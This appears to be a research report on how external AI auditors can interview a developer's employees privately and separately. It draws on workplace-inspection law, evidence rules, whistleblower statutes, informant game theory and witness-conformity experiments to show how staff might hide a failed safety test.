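An auditor with no ties to a developer will still learn little from its staff if a manager sits in on every interview. Workplace inspectors, accident investigators, courts and prison monitors have all faced similar problems, and their rules are much more detailed than anything in AI auditing. But people who call an interview "private" or "separate" may have any of four requirements in mind:

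- No manager or company lawyer is present to hear the answers.
- No fellow witness is present, so nobody hears a colleague's account before giving her own.
- Witnesses do not discuss the questions or their answers between interviews.
- The employer does not punish anyone afterwards for what they said.

An interviewer can secure privacy, separation between witnesses, or protection from retaliation without securing the other two. Five workers may each speak to an inspector alone and then compare notes over lunch. An investigator may keep five witnesses apart while the same company lawyer sits beside each of them. An employee may speak in private and still be fired a month later for having spoken.

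### Interviews without the employer

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has one of the clearest powers to interview staff privately. Under the U.S. Code, its inspectors may enter a workplace and "question privately any such employer, owner, operator, agent, or employee." According to OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the purpose is a free exchange of information. Workers can tell an inspector how long a hazard has existed, how many people it affected and what management did about it. They may also know whether somebody warned the employer about the inspection in advance. Inspectors hold these interviews in private whatever the employer prefers. OSHA treats a manager's attempt to attend as interference and may take legal action.

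In practice, this protection covers only non-managers. An employer may send a representative or a lawyer to an interview with a manager, according to the National Law Review's *No. 2 of 10 Things Every Employer Should Know About OSHA* (2024). This is partly because a manager can speak for the company, and the law often treats her knowledge as the company's. An AI auditor should hesitate to copy this distinction, because it would allow a private interview with the engineer who ran a safety test but not with the executive who decided to release the model despite the results.

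Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may also talk to workers privately, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notices, Instructions and Reports to Workers* (1973), though the company may accompany them during other parts of an inspection. Workers can also bring any past or present condition that they believe broke the rules to an inspector privately. By contrast, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list.

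The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) goes further than either of these American rules. It set up visits to prisons and other places of detention by an international subcommittee and national bodies. States that join must let these visitors interview detainees, and anyone else who may have relevant information, in private and "without witnesses". The visitors also choose whom to interview, which is important because privacy helps much less if the authority under inspection has picked the interviewees.

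In return, the subcommittee normally sends its findings to the state in confidence. It can publish its report if the state asks it to or has already released part of the report, and the UN's Committee against Torture can authorise publication if the state refuses to cooperate. AI developers and auditors could consider a similar exchange, in which the auditor gets very free access to staff but publishes less of what they say. This would be more suitable for an auditor who wants to get problems fixed than for one whose main job is to inform the public. It would also need a body like the Committee against Torture to act when a company didn't cooperate.

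### Keeping witnesses apart

American courts separate witnesses under Federal Rule of Evidence 615. If either side asks, the judge must send witnesses out of the courtroom "so that they cannot hear other witnesses' testimony". *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023) reprints the rule with the official note on its latest amendment. According to the note, the main purpose is to stop witnesses from tailoring what they say to the evidence they have heard.

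A witness can also tailor her testimony by reading a transcript outside the courtroom. Courts used to disagree about whether an exclusion order covered this. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly allowed a judge to prohibit people from passing trial testimony to excluded witnesses and those witnesses from seeking it out. But the judge has to order this specifically, because an ordinary exclusion order only keeps witnesses out of the courtroom.

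The rule also lets a company keep one designated employee in court throughout, even if she will testify later. An AI audit may have someone in a similar role, such as a contact person who arranges the interviews and hears what comes up in them. The auditor would do well to interview her first.

US agencies often separate witnesses in formal investigations, long before any trial. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Investigations* (2001) requires the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, to keep subpoenaed witnesses apart unless the official in charge decides otherwise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same default, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of counsel in interviews conducted under subpoena*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's version, reproduced by FindLaw, also covers "potential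 witnesses". These agencies evidently treat separation as normal procedure rather than an accusation, which may help an AI auditor who worries that asking for it would offend the company. Officials can still make an exception and interview witnesses together where that would be useful.

The NRC defines sequestration as separating witnesses and their lawyers from other witnesses and their lawyers "during an interview", so two reactor operators can comply fully and still spend the evening before the second interview discussing the first. Of the rules described here, only Rule 615 expressly provides for an order to keep testimony from reaching other witnesses outside the room.

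OSHA takes a gentler approach that may work better in an office. Its inspectors tell employees that they have no legal duty to inform anyone, including their employer, that they gave information. Inspectors also explain that telling others may make it harder for the agency to keep their identity secret. This warning gives witnesses their own reason to keep quiet, though mainly about the fact that they talked. It probably matters little to those with nothing to hide.

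An AI developer could order its staff not to discuss the interviews, but a broad order can break the law. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 to settle an SEC case about confidentiality statements it had asked witnesses in internal investigations to sign. The statements warned that employees could be disciplined for discussing the interviews without the legal department's approval. The SEC brought the case even though it knew of nobody whom KBR had stopped from coming forward.

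American labour law also protects the right of most non-managers to discuss their working conditions. An auditor could more safely ask interviewees not to share its questions with colleagues until the round of interviews is over, and tell them they remain free to talk to regulators, their own lawyers and any union. The request is hardly necessary if the auditor interviews everyone in the round at the same time.

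### Whose lawyer is in the room

A company's lawyer represents the company, even when she sits with an employee and helps them. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, can cover what employees tell the company's lawyers. But the privilege belongs to the company, which may later give the employee's words to a prosecutor. The privilege also protects only the communication, not the facts. If an engineer told the company's lawyer that a test had failed, an investigator can't make the engineer repeat that conversation but can ask whether the test failed.

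Legal privilege gives a company a fair reason to be nervous about private interviews. If an employee tells an auditor what the company's lawyers advised, an opponent in a later lawsuit may argue that the company has given up its privilege. To guard against this without a lawyer in the room, staff could receive a short written briefing on leaving legal advice out of their answers, and the auditor could agree to change the subject if it came up.

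*Documents Comprising Regulatory History* (Evans, 1991) collects the papers behind the NRC's rule on company lawyers in interviews, including the agency's proposal of November 1988. In the proposal, the NRC described three recent cases in which a company had offered witnesses its own lawyer, and the lawyer had said in advance that he would tell the company everything that happened in the interview. The NRC thought this pressured witnesses not to reveal anything that could harm their employer. It also thought the arrangement would make a promise of confidentiality worthless and let the company use what it learned to influence what investigators heard next.

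The agency was much less concerned if the employee chose an outside lawyer and the company only paid, as long as the payment agreement didn't discourage her from speaking freely. This distinction is sensible for AI audits because an engineer at a large developer may well be able to afford a lawyer, but is more likely to consult one if somebody else pays.

In 1990 the NRC allowed its officials to exclude a lawyer who represented several interests if they had a "reasonable basis" to think that he might obstruct, impede or impair the investigation. A federal appeals court struck this down in 1991 because it did too little to protect a witness's right to choose her lawyer. The NRC (1992) then announced that officials would need "concrete evidence" that the lawyer's presence would obstruct and impede the investigation. Such evidence must be hard to get, because most of the harm lies in what the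 witness doesn't say. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rule still uses the looser "reasonable basis" test.

These cases concern people whom the government compels to testify. Because a private auditor doesn't compel anyone to talk, it can require, as a condition of the audit, that company lawyers stay out of the interviews.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) instead restricts what the person accompanying a witness may do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Representation during an interview*, anyone the NTSB interviews may bring one representative of their choosing, who may be a lawyer. The representative may support and advise the witness, but may not add to the testimony or advocate for the witness's employer. The investigator can remove a representative who breaks these rules.

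A witness could presumably choose the company's lawyer under this rule. A lawyer who stayed silent would comply with it but would still hear every answer. The rule is therefore better at preventing interference than at keeping answers from the employer.

The employer's lawyer may also speak to the witness before the investigator does. NATCA (2016), the union of US air traffic controllers, describes a "pre-interview" with a lawyer from the controllers' employer, the Federal Aviation Administration. The lawyer explains that she is there to represent the agency and protect it against future lawsuits, and tells the controller about the right to a personal representative. Some controllers will therefore have gone over events with their employer's lawyer shortly before the official interview.

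An employee may want a personal representative because she made the mistake the auditor is asking about, or because she is unsure what her confidentiality agreement allows her to say. The company's lawyer can't give her disinterested advice on either matter. A representative who also acts for her colleagues could carry information between them, so in the Chemical Safety Board's voluntary interviews a representative may normally act for only one witness. In the SEC's formal investigations, the Code of Federal Regulations allows a witness's lawyer to take notes, but only for the witness's use. An AI auditor could easily adopt both limits.

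### What auditors' own standards require

Ordinary audit standards contain much less guidance on interviewing staff privately and apart. The 2018 edition of ISO 19011, the international guidance on auditing management systems, recommends that auditors interview people at suitable levels, put them at ease, explain any note-taking and go over the results with them. It also allows the audited organisation to appoint guides, who may help to identify interviewees and witness the audit on the organisation's behalf. A company could follow this guidance with a manager present at every interview.

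Financial auditors in the United States have a stricter rule about what interviews can prove. Under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, asking company staff questions, which auditors call inquiry, is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about a relevant claim in the accounts or about whether a control works. If ten employees say a customer has paid, the auditor must still look for the payment. The board's standards also require auditors to ask managers and others about fraud and to gather further evidence when answers are inconsistent, but they don't require auditors to question these people separately.

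This makes sense in financial audits, where auditors can usually get better evidence than testimony, such as a bank's confirmation of an account balance. But no comparable outside party can confirm that a safety team discussed a warning and decided to ignore it, and the decision may have left no record. AI auditors should adopt the rule that inquiry alone is not enough, but they will sometimes have no other evidence. In those cases, it matters more than it does in finance whether the witnesses had a chance to agree on their answers.

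SEC Rule 13b2-2 bans executives from misleading or coercing a financial auditor. The ban also covers anyone acting under their direction who knows, or should know, that such conduct could make the financial statements materially misleading. An executive who coached staff to hide a debt from the financial auditor would break this rule, but coaching them to hide a failed safety test from METR generally wouldn't, because METR does not audit the company's accounts.

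None of these three requires an auditor to interview staff apart from their employer or from one another. The table compares them with the legal regimes.

| Rules | Employer absent | Fellow witnesses absent | No discussion between interviews | No retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA inspections | Yes, for non-managers | Normally, as interviews are private | No ban; advice about confidentiality | Yes |
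| NRC inspections and subpoenaed interviews | Private talks during inspections; under subpoena, a company lawyer may attend unless officials have concrete evidence of obstruction | Yes, by default under subpoena | No | Yes, under a separate federal law |
| Chemical Safety Board | No general ban; similar power to exclude lawyers | Yes, by default under subpoena | No | Not in its interview rules |
| Optional Protocol | Yes, the detaining authority must stay out | Yes | No | Yes, even if the information is false |
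| Rule 615 | No, one company representative may stay | Yes, if a party asks | Only if the judge orders it | Not in this rule |
| NTSB interviews | No, but the witness's representative may not advocate for the employer | Not in this rule | Not in this rule | Not in this rule |
| ISO 19011 | No | No | No | No |
| US financial audits | No | No | No | Partly, under Sarbanes-Oxley |

### Protection for speaking to a private auditor

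The law prohibits an employer from dismissing or discriminating against an employee for taking part in an OSHA inspection. The Optional Protocol's protection is broader, because it prohibits officials from punishing anyone for giving information to the visitors, "whether true or false". Protecting false statements matters because witnesses are often unsure of their facts, and because an authority that could punish false statements would also get to judge which statements were false.

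AI developers' staff have some protection when they report problems to certain people, but generally not when they report them to an auditor the company has invited in. Rule 21F-17 covers communication with SEC staff about securities law. The SEC has enforced it against private companies as well as listed ones, so it can protect an employee of an unlisted AI developer who tells the SEC that the company misled investors, but not if she tells METR the same thing.

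California's SB 53 deals with AI safety directly but has a similar gap. Frontier developers may not prevent certain employees from disclosing serious dangers, or retaliate against them for doing so. The law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include private auditors, even those who work on site with "employee-like access".

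SB 53 has two further limits. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could exclude an engineer on a product team who notices a problem. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Much of what an auditor wants to hear is less serious. An employee who says that a safety review felt rushed, or that nobody reads the monitoring reports, might well not qualify even if she told the attorney general.

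The Sarbanes-Oxley Act perhaps comes closest to covering reports to a private auditor. It protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor or to anyone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate misconduct. A lawyer could argue that this includes an auditor the company has engaged. But the report must concern certain kinds of fraud or a breach of SEC rules, so reporting a skipped safety test would not qualify unless, for example, the company had also deceived its shareholders about it.

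A developer could narrow the gap by letting the auditor run its internal reporting channel. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel, and EU whistleblower law expressly allows an outside party to operate one. A report made to the auditor through this channel might legally count as a report to the company. This is untested in California, and it would help only with disclosures serious enough to qualify, not with ordinary interview remarks.

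The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers suggests that this gap has practical consequences. An employee may have legal protection if she reports a catastrophic risk to her manager, but none if she reports it to the independent auditor her company has publicly welcomed. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by adding accredited auditors to the list of people to whom staff may safely report. They would also need to protect honest answers to an auditor's questions, whether or not they reveal a catastrophe.

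### What an auditor would need by contract

A voluntary auditor has none of a public investigator's powers unless the developer grants them. The developer can grant most, but not all, of these powers by contract.

| Power or protection | Basis for public investigators | What a voluntary auditor could agree with a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding the employer | Statute for OSHA inspections; agency regulation for NRC inspections | No manager or company lawyer attends, even when the interviewee is a manager |
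| Choosing witnesses | Authority to question employees; subpoenas | A full staff list, and permission to contact anyone without telling the company |
| Keeping witnesses apart | Sequestration rules | The auditor sets the timetable, and the company does not question interviewees about what they said |
| Compelling answers | Subpoenas that a court can enforce | The company encourages staff to take part; nobody can force them |
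| Punishing lies | Criminal law on false statements to federal officials | The auditor may report that someone misled it |
| Preventing retaliation | Statute | A written promise that employees themselves can enforce |

Auditors can obtain some of these terms. In 2025, Anthropic allowed METR to contact employees privately and interview them one to one, though no law required it.

The promise not to question interviewees afterwards would be new, judging by the published agreements, and it deserves more attention. An employee will find it hard to refuse to answer her manager, even when the question is a friendly "how did it go?" Keeping the manager out of the interview achieves much less if the manager hears a summary an hour later.

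If the clause against retaliation appears only in the contract between the developer and the auditor, an employee who lost her job might be unable to rely on it, because a contract ordinarily gives rights only to its parties. The developer could instead promise its staff directly, in writing, that it will not retaliate, and release them from their confidentiality agreements for conversations with the auditor. It could reasonably keep the right to discipline someone who deliberately lied, provided that an outside arbitrator decided whether she had.

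Under OSHA's rules, an employer can point out which areas contain trade secrets, but it can't choose which workers an inspector may question. Inspectors label the secret material, keep it confidential and face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs if they disclose it. If an AI developer objects that free access to staff would endanger its trade secrets, a private auditor can accept heavy contractual penalties for leaks, though it can't make them punishable by prison.

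A contract cannot make an unwilling person talk. Employees may refuse even an OSHA interview or end it at any time, according to the National Law Review's *No. 3 of 10 Things Every Employer Should Know About OSHA*, although the agency can then issue a subpoena. A legal right to interview people does not guarantee candour either, as UN weapons inspectors found when they tried to interview Iraqi scientists. If the contract allows it, a voluntary auditor can at least report how many people refused, which of these terms it asked for and which the developer turned down.

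## Theory of what coordinated informants reveal

An auditor that negotiates good terms still has to decide how many employees to interview, in what order, and how far to believe them when they agree. Probability theory gives fairly clear answers to the numerical questions, and economists have modelled informants who have reasons to distort the truth. None of this work is based on AI companies, so this section applies it to an invented AI developer with 40 employees, four of whom know that it concealed a failed safety test.

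### Reaching the people who know

The auditor picks five of the 40 at random. The chance that all five know nothing is 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36, or 57 per cent, so the auditor has a 43 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the four. A single random interview would have only a 10 per cent chance, which helps to explain why METR's single interview at Anthropic was such weak evidence.

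Someone who knows about the test may still not disclose it. Suppose each of the four would disclose it in an interview with probability 0.2. If the auditor interviews all four and each decides independently, the probability that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If they all give the same answer, because they agreed on it or their employer gave it to them, there is only one decision and the probability falls to 20 per cent, even though each person is as honest as before.

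| Whom the auditor interviews | Reaches at least one of the four | Hears the fact if they decide independently | Hears the fact if they act as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at random | 43% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 at random | 70% | 19% | 14% |
| 20 at random | 95% | 35% | 19% |
| All 40 | 100% | 59% | 20% |
| 5 at random from a team of ten that includes all four | 98% | 35% | 20% |

With five random interviews, coordination makes almost no difference. The auditor usually reaches at most one of the four informants, and loses little if that person has an agreement with colleagues the auditor never meets. Separation starts to help once the auditor interviews several people who know the same thing. The quickest way to reach several such people is to work out which team would know, since five interviews in that team are as good as 20 across the company.

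For the same reason, an employer that picks the interviewees can do more damage than one that coaches them. If it knows who the four are and leaves them out, the auditor could interview all 36 other employees, alone and at the same time, and hear nothing. Letting the auditor choose some of the names only partly fixes this. If the employer picks three of the five and the auditor draws the other two at random from the remaining 37, the chance of reaching one of the four is 1 − (33/37 × 32/36), or 21 per cent. An employer that can't identify the four can still pick its most loyal staff, which doesn't change the first column of the table but lowers the 0.2.

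With the same numbers, interviews in which nobody mentions a failed test are weak evidence that the company isn't hiding one. Suppose the auditor initially puts the probability that it is hiding one at 50 per cent. After five random interviews with no mention of a failed test, that probability should fall to about 47 per cent. Even after interviewing all 40, it should fall only to 29 per cent if the four decide independently whether to speak, and to 44 per cent if they act as one.

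### How much agreement proves

Auditors often need to decide whether to believe an answer they have been given. Suppose three employees each say that the company completed its safety tests. Each would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so each answer is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the answers are independent, meaning that one employee's answer doesn't help predict another's once we know whether the claim is true, the auditor can multiply these ratios to get 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. An auditor who started at even odds should now be about 96 per cent confident that the claim is true.

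If the three employees are repeating one briefing, their answers count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is worth at most 3 to 1, or 75 per cent confidence, assuming whoever wrote the briefing was as reliable as an ordinary employee. If the employer would have issued the same briefing whether or not the claim was true, the three answers provide no evidence. Innocent discussion among the employees can have a similar effect.

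Usually the auditor can't tell whether there was a briefing. Suppose it puts the chance at one in five, and assumes that after a briefing everybody gives the same answer. Three matching answers are then worth

(0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.3³ + 0.2 × 0.3),

or about 9 to 1. A fairly mild suspicion has removed two thirds of the value of the agreement.

Adding interviews helps only up to a point. The ratio in favour of the claim peaks at just under 11 to 1 with four matching answers and drops below 8 to 1 with ten. Ten honest people would all confirm a true claim only about 35 per cent of the time, so as interviews are added, unanimity increasingly becomes a sign of a briefing. If nine people confirm the claim and one denies it, the ratio rises to about 2,800 to 1, because in this model one dissenter proves that there was no briefing. Auditors shouldn't take that figure literally, since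 some people ignore briefings. But a little disagreement can make the other answers more credible, and an auditor that can rule out a briefing gains more than it would from several extra interviews.

### One after another or all at once

Sequential interviews let the auditor improve its questions, but they also give early interviewees time to tell later ones what was asked. Suppose that after each interview there is a 15 per cent chance that word reaches everyone still waiting. The fifth interviewee then has a 52 per cent chance (0.85⁴) of not having heard the questions, and the tenth has a 23 per cent chance. On average, 3.7 of the first five interviewees will not have heard them.

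To compare this loss with the gain from better questions, suppose an interview is worth 1 if the employee is unbriefed and nothing if the employee has been briefed. Five simultaneous interviews are then worth 5. If the interviews are held in sequence and each adds g to the value of every later one, the fifth is worth 1 + 4g if the employee is still unbriefed. The sequence is worth the sum of 0.85ᵏ × (1 + kg) for k from 0 to 4, which exceeds 5 if g is more than about 0.21.

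| Chance of a leak after each interview | Fifth interviewee still unbriefed | Improvement per interview at which a sequence breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 6% |
| 15% | 52% | 21% |
| 30% | 24% | 61% |

An auditor investigating an unfamiliar incident could easily beat 21 per cent, because the first interview may reveal what the inquiry should be about. An auditor checking whether a team followed a written procedure already knows what to ask and would gain very little from interviewing in sequence. The leak rate depends mostly on how closely the interviewees work together and how long the round lasts. Holding five interviews in one day instead of over two weeks gives staff less time to talk to each other, but it also reduces the auditor's time to think.

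The calculation undervalues sequential interviews because it counts an interview with a briefed employee as worthless, when someone who has heard the questions may just be better prepared. If a briefed interview is worth half as much as an unbriefed one, and better questions help only with unbriefed staff, the break-even point at a 15 per cent leak rate falls to about 10 per cent.

### Informants with a stake in the answer

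So far an employee has either disclosed a fact or kept quiet, but employees may also shade their answers to lead the auditor to a particular conclusion. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, study a decision maker who consults two experts with such motives. The truth is a number θ between 0 and 1, which could stand for the risk from an AI model, and both experts know it exactly. The first expert reports a number, the second hears that report and adds his own, and the decision maker then makes an estimate. She wants her estimate to equal θ. Each expert wants it to equal θ + b, where b is his own bias, and everyone knows both biases. In the simplest version, each person's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and the number that person wanted. The experts face no penalty for lying and nobody can check their reports, so economists call such advice cheap talk.

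A biased expert can't credibly report an exact number, because the decision maker would expect him to have shifted it, so he can only convey a rough range. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, two experts want the estimate to be too high, one by 1/40 of the scale and the other by 1/9. The decision maker learns only which of four ranges contains the truth, and the widest covers about two thirds of the scale.

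Two experts never reveal everything in this model. If they are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better for the decision maker than consulting only the less biased one, since the second expert has no reason to correct an exaggeration that also suits him. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both helps, and two experts who would each be useless alone can reveal the exact truth over part of the scale. The benefit disappears if both are extreme, or if an extremist speaks last. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that experts with opposed biases may reveal the whole truth in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

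Employees who own shares in the developer plausibly have biases in the same direction, because a finding of serious risk could reduce the value of their shares. Interviewing several of them is more useful than Krishna and Morgan's model implies, since the model, taken literally, would have an auditor interview only the employee with the smallest stake. The experts in the model both know everything, whereas one engineer may know about a failed test and another about the decision to release the AI model anyway. The second expert also hears what the first one said, which private interviews can prevent. Krishna and Morgan note that a second expert would certainly help if neither knew that the decision maker was consulting the other.

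Staff who have left may be biased in the opposite direction. A researcher who sold her shares and left after a dispute might want the auditor to find more risk than there is, and under the model her account is useful for this reason. If she kept her shares, she may still lean the same way as her former colleagues, so the auditor should ask about shareholdings as well as grievances. Her knowledge also ends on the day she left. If the auditor later brings her together with current staff, the results on debate support letting each side reply, and the result on extremists suggests not giving the last word to the person with the most extreme view.

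*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) considers experts who report simultaneously. A draft (Battaglini, 1999) describes a simple rule that almost works when there is only one question. Suppose two shareholders both want the auditor to underestimate a risk, and the auditor always believes the more alarming answer. If one is honest, the other gains nothing by understating the risk, because the auditor will ignore the lower figure. Overstating it would only hurt her, so both may as well tell the truth.

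This rule fails if the two experts meet first and agree to understate the risk, which is a strong theoretical argument for keeping witnesses apart. It also fails if experts occasionally make honest mistakes, because the more alarming answer might then be wrong. Once the auditor allows for that, experts can again gain by shading the truth.

Battaglini's main result concerns cases with two questions at once. Suppose the auditor wants to know how dangerous a model is and how well the security team did its job. A product manager wants the model to look safe but doesn't care how the security team comes across. The head of security wants her team to look good but has no stake in the model. The auditor can believe the head of security about the model and the product manager about the security team, because neither has a reason to lie about the question they are trusted on.

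The result also covers experts who care about both questions. Each expert's bias can be drawn as an arrow from the truth to the pair of conclusions he would like the auditor to reach. As long as the two arrows, x₁ and x₂, don't lie along the same line (x₁ ≠ αx₂ for any number α), the auditor can recombine the questions so that each expert is honest about one combination. The length of the arrows doesn't matter, so even very biased experts can together reveal everything. The draft warns against expecting this literally in real life, since the result assumes that both experts know the whole truth and that everyone understands one another's motives well enough.

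Shared equity tends to align informants' biases, because every shareholder wants the company to look good on both questions. In theory, an auditor can learn the truth from two informants whose biases differ even slightly in direction. But the auditor in effect finds the truth where two lines cross, and when the biases are closely aligned, the lines are almost parallel, so a small mistake about either moves the crossing point a long way. A former employee who wants the company to look bad on everything doesn't help, because opposite biases also make the lines almost parallel. Someone who left for reasons unconnected with the company's valuation, such as a quarrel over credit for a project, might be a better choice.

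Timing also matters in this model. If the second expert hears the first one's report, Battaglini's result guarantees full honesty only when the two arrows are at right angles. This is another reason to avoid sharing early answers with later interviewees, even if nobody is coaching them.

### Deals between informants

In the two-question model, experts can talk beforehand without doing harm, because one of them would always gain by breaking a dishonest agreement, at least when losses grow with the square of the distance. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, examine what happens when informants can enforce an agreement. In their model, a government decides how much of a public good to provide, and each of two citizens privately knows whether he values it highly. Their values are positively correlated, so one citizen's answer is a clue to the other's.

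Without collusion, the government can get the truth from both informants at no cost by making them bet on each other's answers. As an invented example, suppose that whatever one employee has seen, a second has also seen with probability 0.8. Each receives $100 if their answers match and pays a $400 fine if they differ. If both are honest, each breaks even on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0). An employee who lies while the other is honest loses $300 on average (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 400 = −300). But if the two agree on an answer in advance, each collects $100 whatever the truth is.

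The same scheme therefore gives informants a reason to collude, as the longer working paper, Laffont and Martimort (1998), points out. The paper adds a third party who coordinates the citizens' answers, moves money between them and enforces the arrangement. The government can still obtain the truth, but it now has to leave some profit to citizens who value the good highly, and it provides less of the good than would be ideal. This extra cost almost vanishes when the citizens' values nearly always match, because the government can then threaten to cancel the project whenever the answers differ, which would very rarely happen if citizens answered honestly.

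An AI auditor can't pay or fine anyone, so it can't use these schemes. The model is more useful for thinking about who would enforce a false account. Colleagues who agree to hide a failed test have little besides loyalty to make them keep the agreement, and one of them may reconsider once she is alone with the auditor. Their employer can enforce it much better because it controls pay, promotion and dismissal, but it can't punish someone for breaking the agreement unless it finds out. The employer loses most of its ability to enforce the agreement if the interview is private, nobody questions her afterwards and the auditor's report doesn't reveal that she broke it.

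### Why the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit

Separate questioning may remind people of the prisoner's dilemma, in which police hold two suspects in different cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, although both would be better off if neither did.

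In the prisoner's dilemma, the pressure to confess comes entirely from the prison sentences, and a voluntary auditor has none to offer. An employee who tells the auditor about a failed test may lose her job, and she loses nothing by staying quiet. Unless her conscience or her worry about the danger outweighs that risk, she will stay quiet whatever her colleague does. If both do so, both get the outcome they prefer, so there is no dilemma. Separate cells aren't essential to the original story either, because two suspects who could talk to each other would still each do best to confess unless they could make a binding promise.

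Companies face something much closer to the prisoner's dilemma when an authority can fine them and treat the first to confess leniently, as competition authorities do with cartels. The bounty that Brundage and colleagues suggest for employees who disclose hidden computing power would put employees in a similar position, but an ordinary AI audit has no such fines, leniency or bounties.

Employees who would like to speak up probably face a different problem, which is that nobody wants to do it alone. Suppose that speaking up alongside a colleague is worth 1 to an employee, because the company fixes the problem and can't easily dismiss them both. Speaking up alone is worth −3, and silence is worth 0. She should speak only if she thinks the probability that her colleague will speak is above 75 per cent. Keeping the two apart can make them less willing to speak, since neither can find out what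 the other intends.

Contact between witnesses can therefore help an auditor. If the four who know about the failed test trusted one another enough to come forward together, the auditor would be certain to hear about it. If each decided alone, the chance would be 59 per cent. An auditor could interview people separately by default and still agree to see a group that asks to come in together. The employer might have sent the group, so the auditor should also speak to each member alone.

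### Intimidation and deniability

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an informant whom the wrongdoer can threaten. A principal wants to use the informant's messages to decide when to intervene, and the wrongdoer threatens to retaliate against her if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after she sends a message, every intervention shows that she talked, so the threat applies only when she has informed. A principal who responds too readily to information therefore stops receiving any.

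In an audit, the intervention might be a request for the records of the failed test. Suppose the employer will punish an employee whenever the auditor requests the records, and the punishment is equivalent to losing $100,000. If the auditor requests them if and only if the employee talks, talking raises her expected loss by $100,000. If the auditor would also request them half the time when she stayed silent, talking raises her expected loss by only $50,000, because she would already face a 50% chance of punishment. In general, talking raises her expected loss by (r₁ − r₀) × L, where r₁ and r₀ are the chances of a request with and without her disclosure, and L is the loss if the employer retaliates.

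Routine requests also make it harder for the employer to know whom to blame. If an employee talks with probability 0.2, and the auditor asks for the records whenever she talks and half the time when she doesn't, the probability that she talked, given a request, is only one third (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)). She can therefore plausibly deny it. But many of the auditor's requests will lead nowhere. Researchers have tested a form of deniable reporting in a factory.

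Deniability also depends on whom else the auditor interviewed. If the auditor interviews five people at random and reaches at least one of the four who know about the failed test, there is an 84 per cent chance of having reached exactly one. With 20 random interviews, that chance falls to 26 per cent. When only one of the four has been interviewed, an employer that knows who the four are and has a list of the interviewees could identify the source. Some interviews are therefore worth holding even if the auditor expects to learn nothing from them, because they make the source harder to identify.

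Requiring corroboration can undermine all of this. If the auditor raises a concern only after two people have disclosed it, the chance that it raises the failed test drops from 59 to 18 per cent, even if it interviews all four. The rule may also make people less willing to talk, since a disclosure that nobody else makes exposes an employee to some risk and achieves nothing. If the rule halves each person's chance of disclosing the failed test, the chance that the auditor raises it falls to 5 per cent.

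Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, find an extreme version of this problem in a model of an abuser with several potential victims. If the punishment for a convicted abuser is large compared with what he gains, victims become more willing to report when they expect others to. The abuser also has less reason to harm one victim if he has harmed another, so a victim who has been harmed has less reason to expect others to back her up. Together, these effects can make reports almost worthless as evidence and leave abuse common. One remedy they propose is a smaller punishment.

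Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, reach a similar result when a court adds up several accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one unspecified offence. Neither model fits an AI audit closely, because employees who know about a failed test are generally witnesses rather than victims, and all four saw the same event. Both models still give an auditor some reason to assess each allegation separately instead of combining several vague complaints into a verdict that something must be wrong.

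An auditor that needs corroboration before it acts could promise to hold back an employee's disclosure until a second employee independently raises the same matter. The first employee would then never be the only source, but the auditor would never reveal a fact that only one person knew.

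## Experiments with separated and joined witnesses

Economic models of informants mostly assume that everyone knows the truth and chooses how much of it to tell. Real witnesses also forget, guess and borrow details from one another, so an auditor can get a wrong or second-hand account from people who are trying to help. Psychologists have studied this in experiments with honest witnesses, and have also tested pairs who agreed on a lie beforehand. Many of the participants were students, and the events were mostly short videos or staged outings, which limits what an auditor of AI developers can conclude from the results.

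### How honest witnesses come to agree

In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each with details missing from the other. Some pairs then discussed the event, while the rest were not allowed to, and everyone took a recall test alone. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71 per cent reported something they could only have learned from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

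The borrowed details did appear in the partner's video, so an auditor in the same position could mistake one true observation for two.

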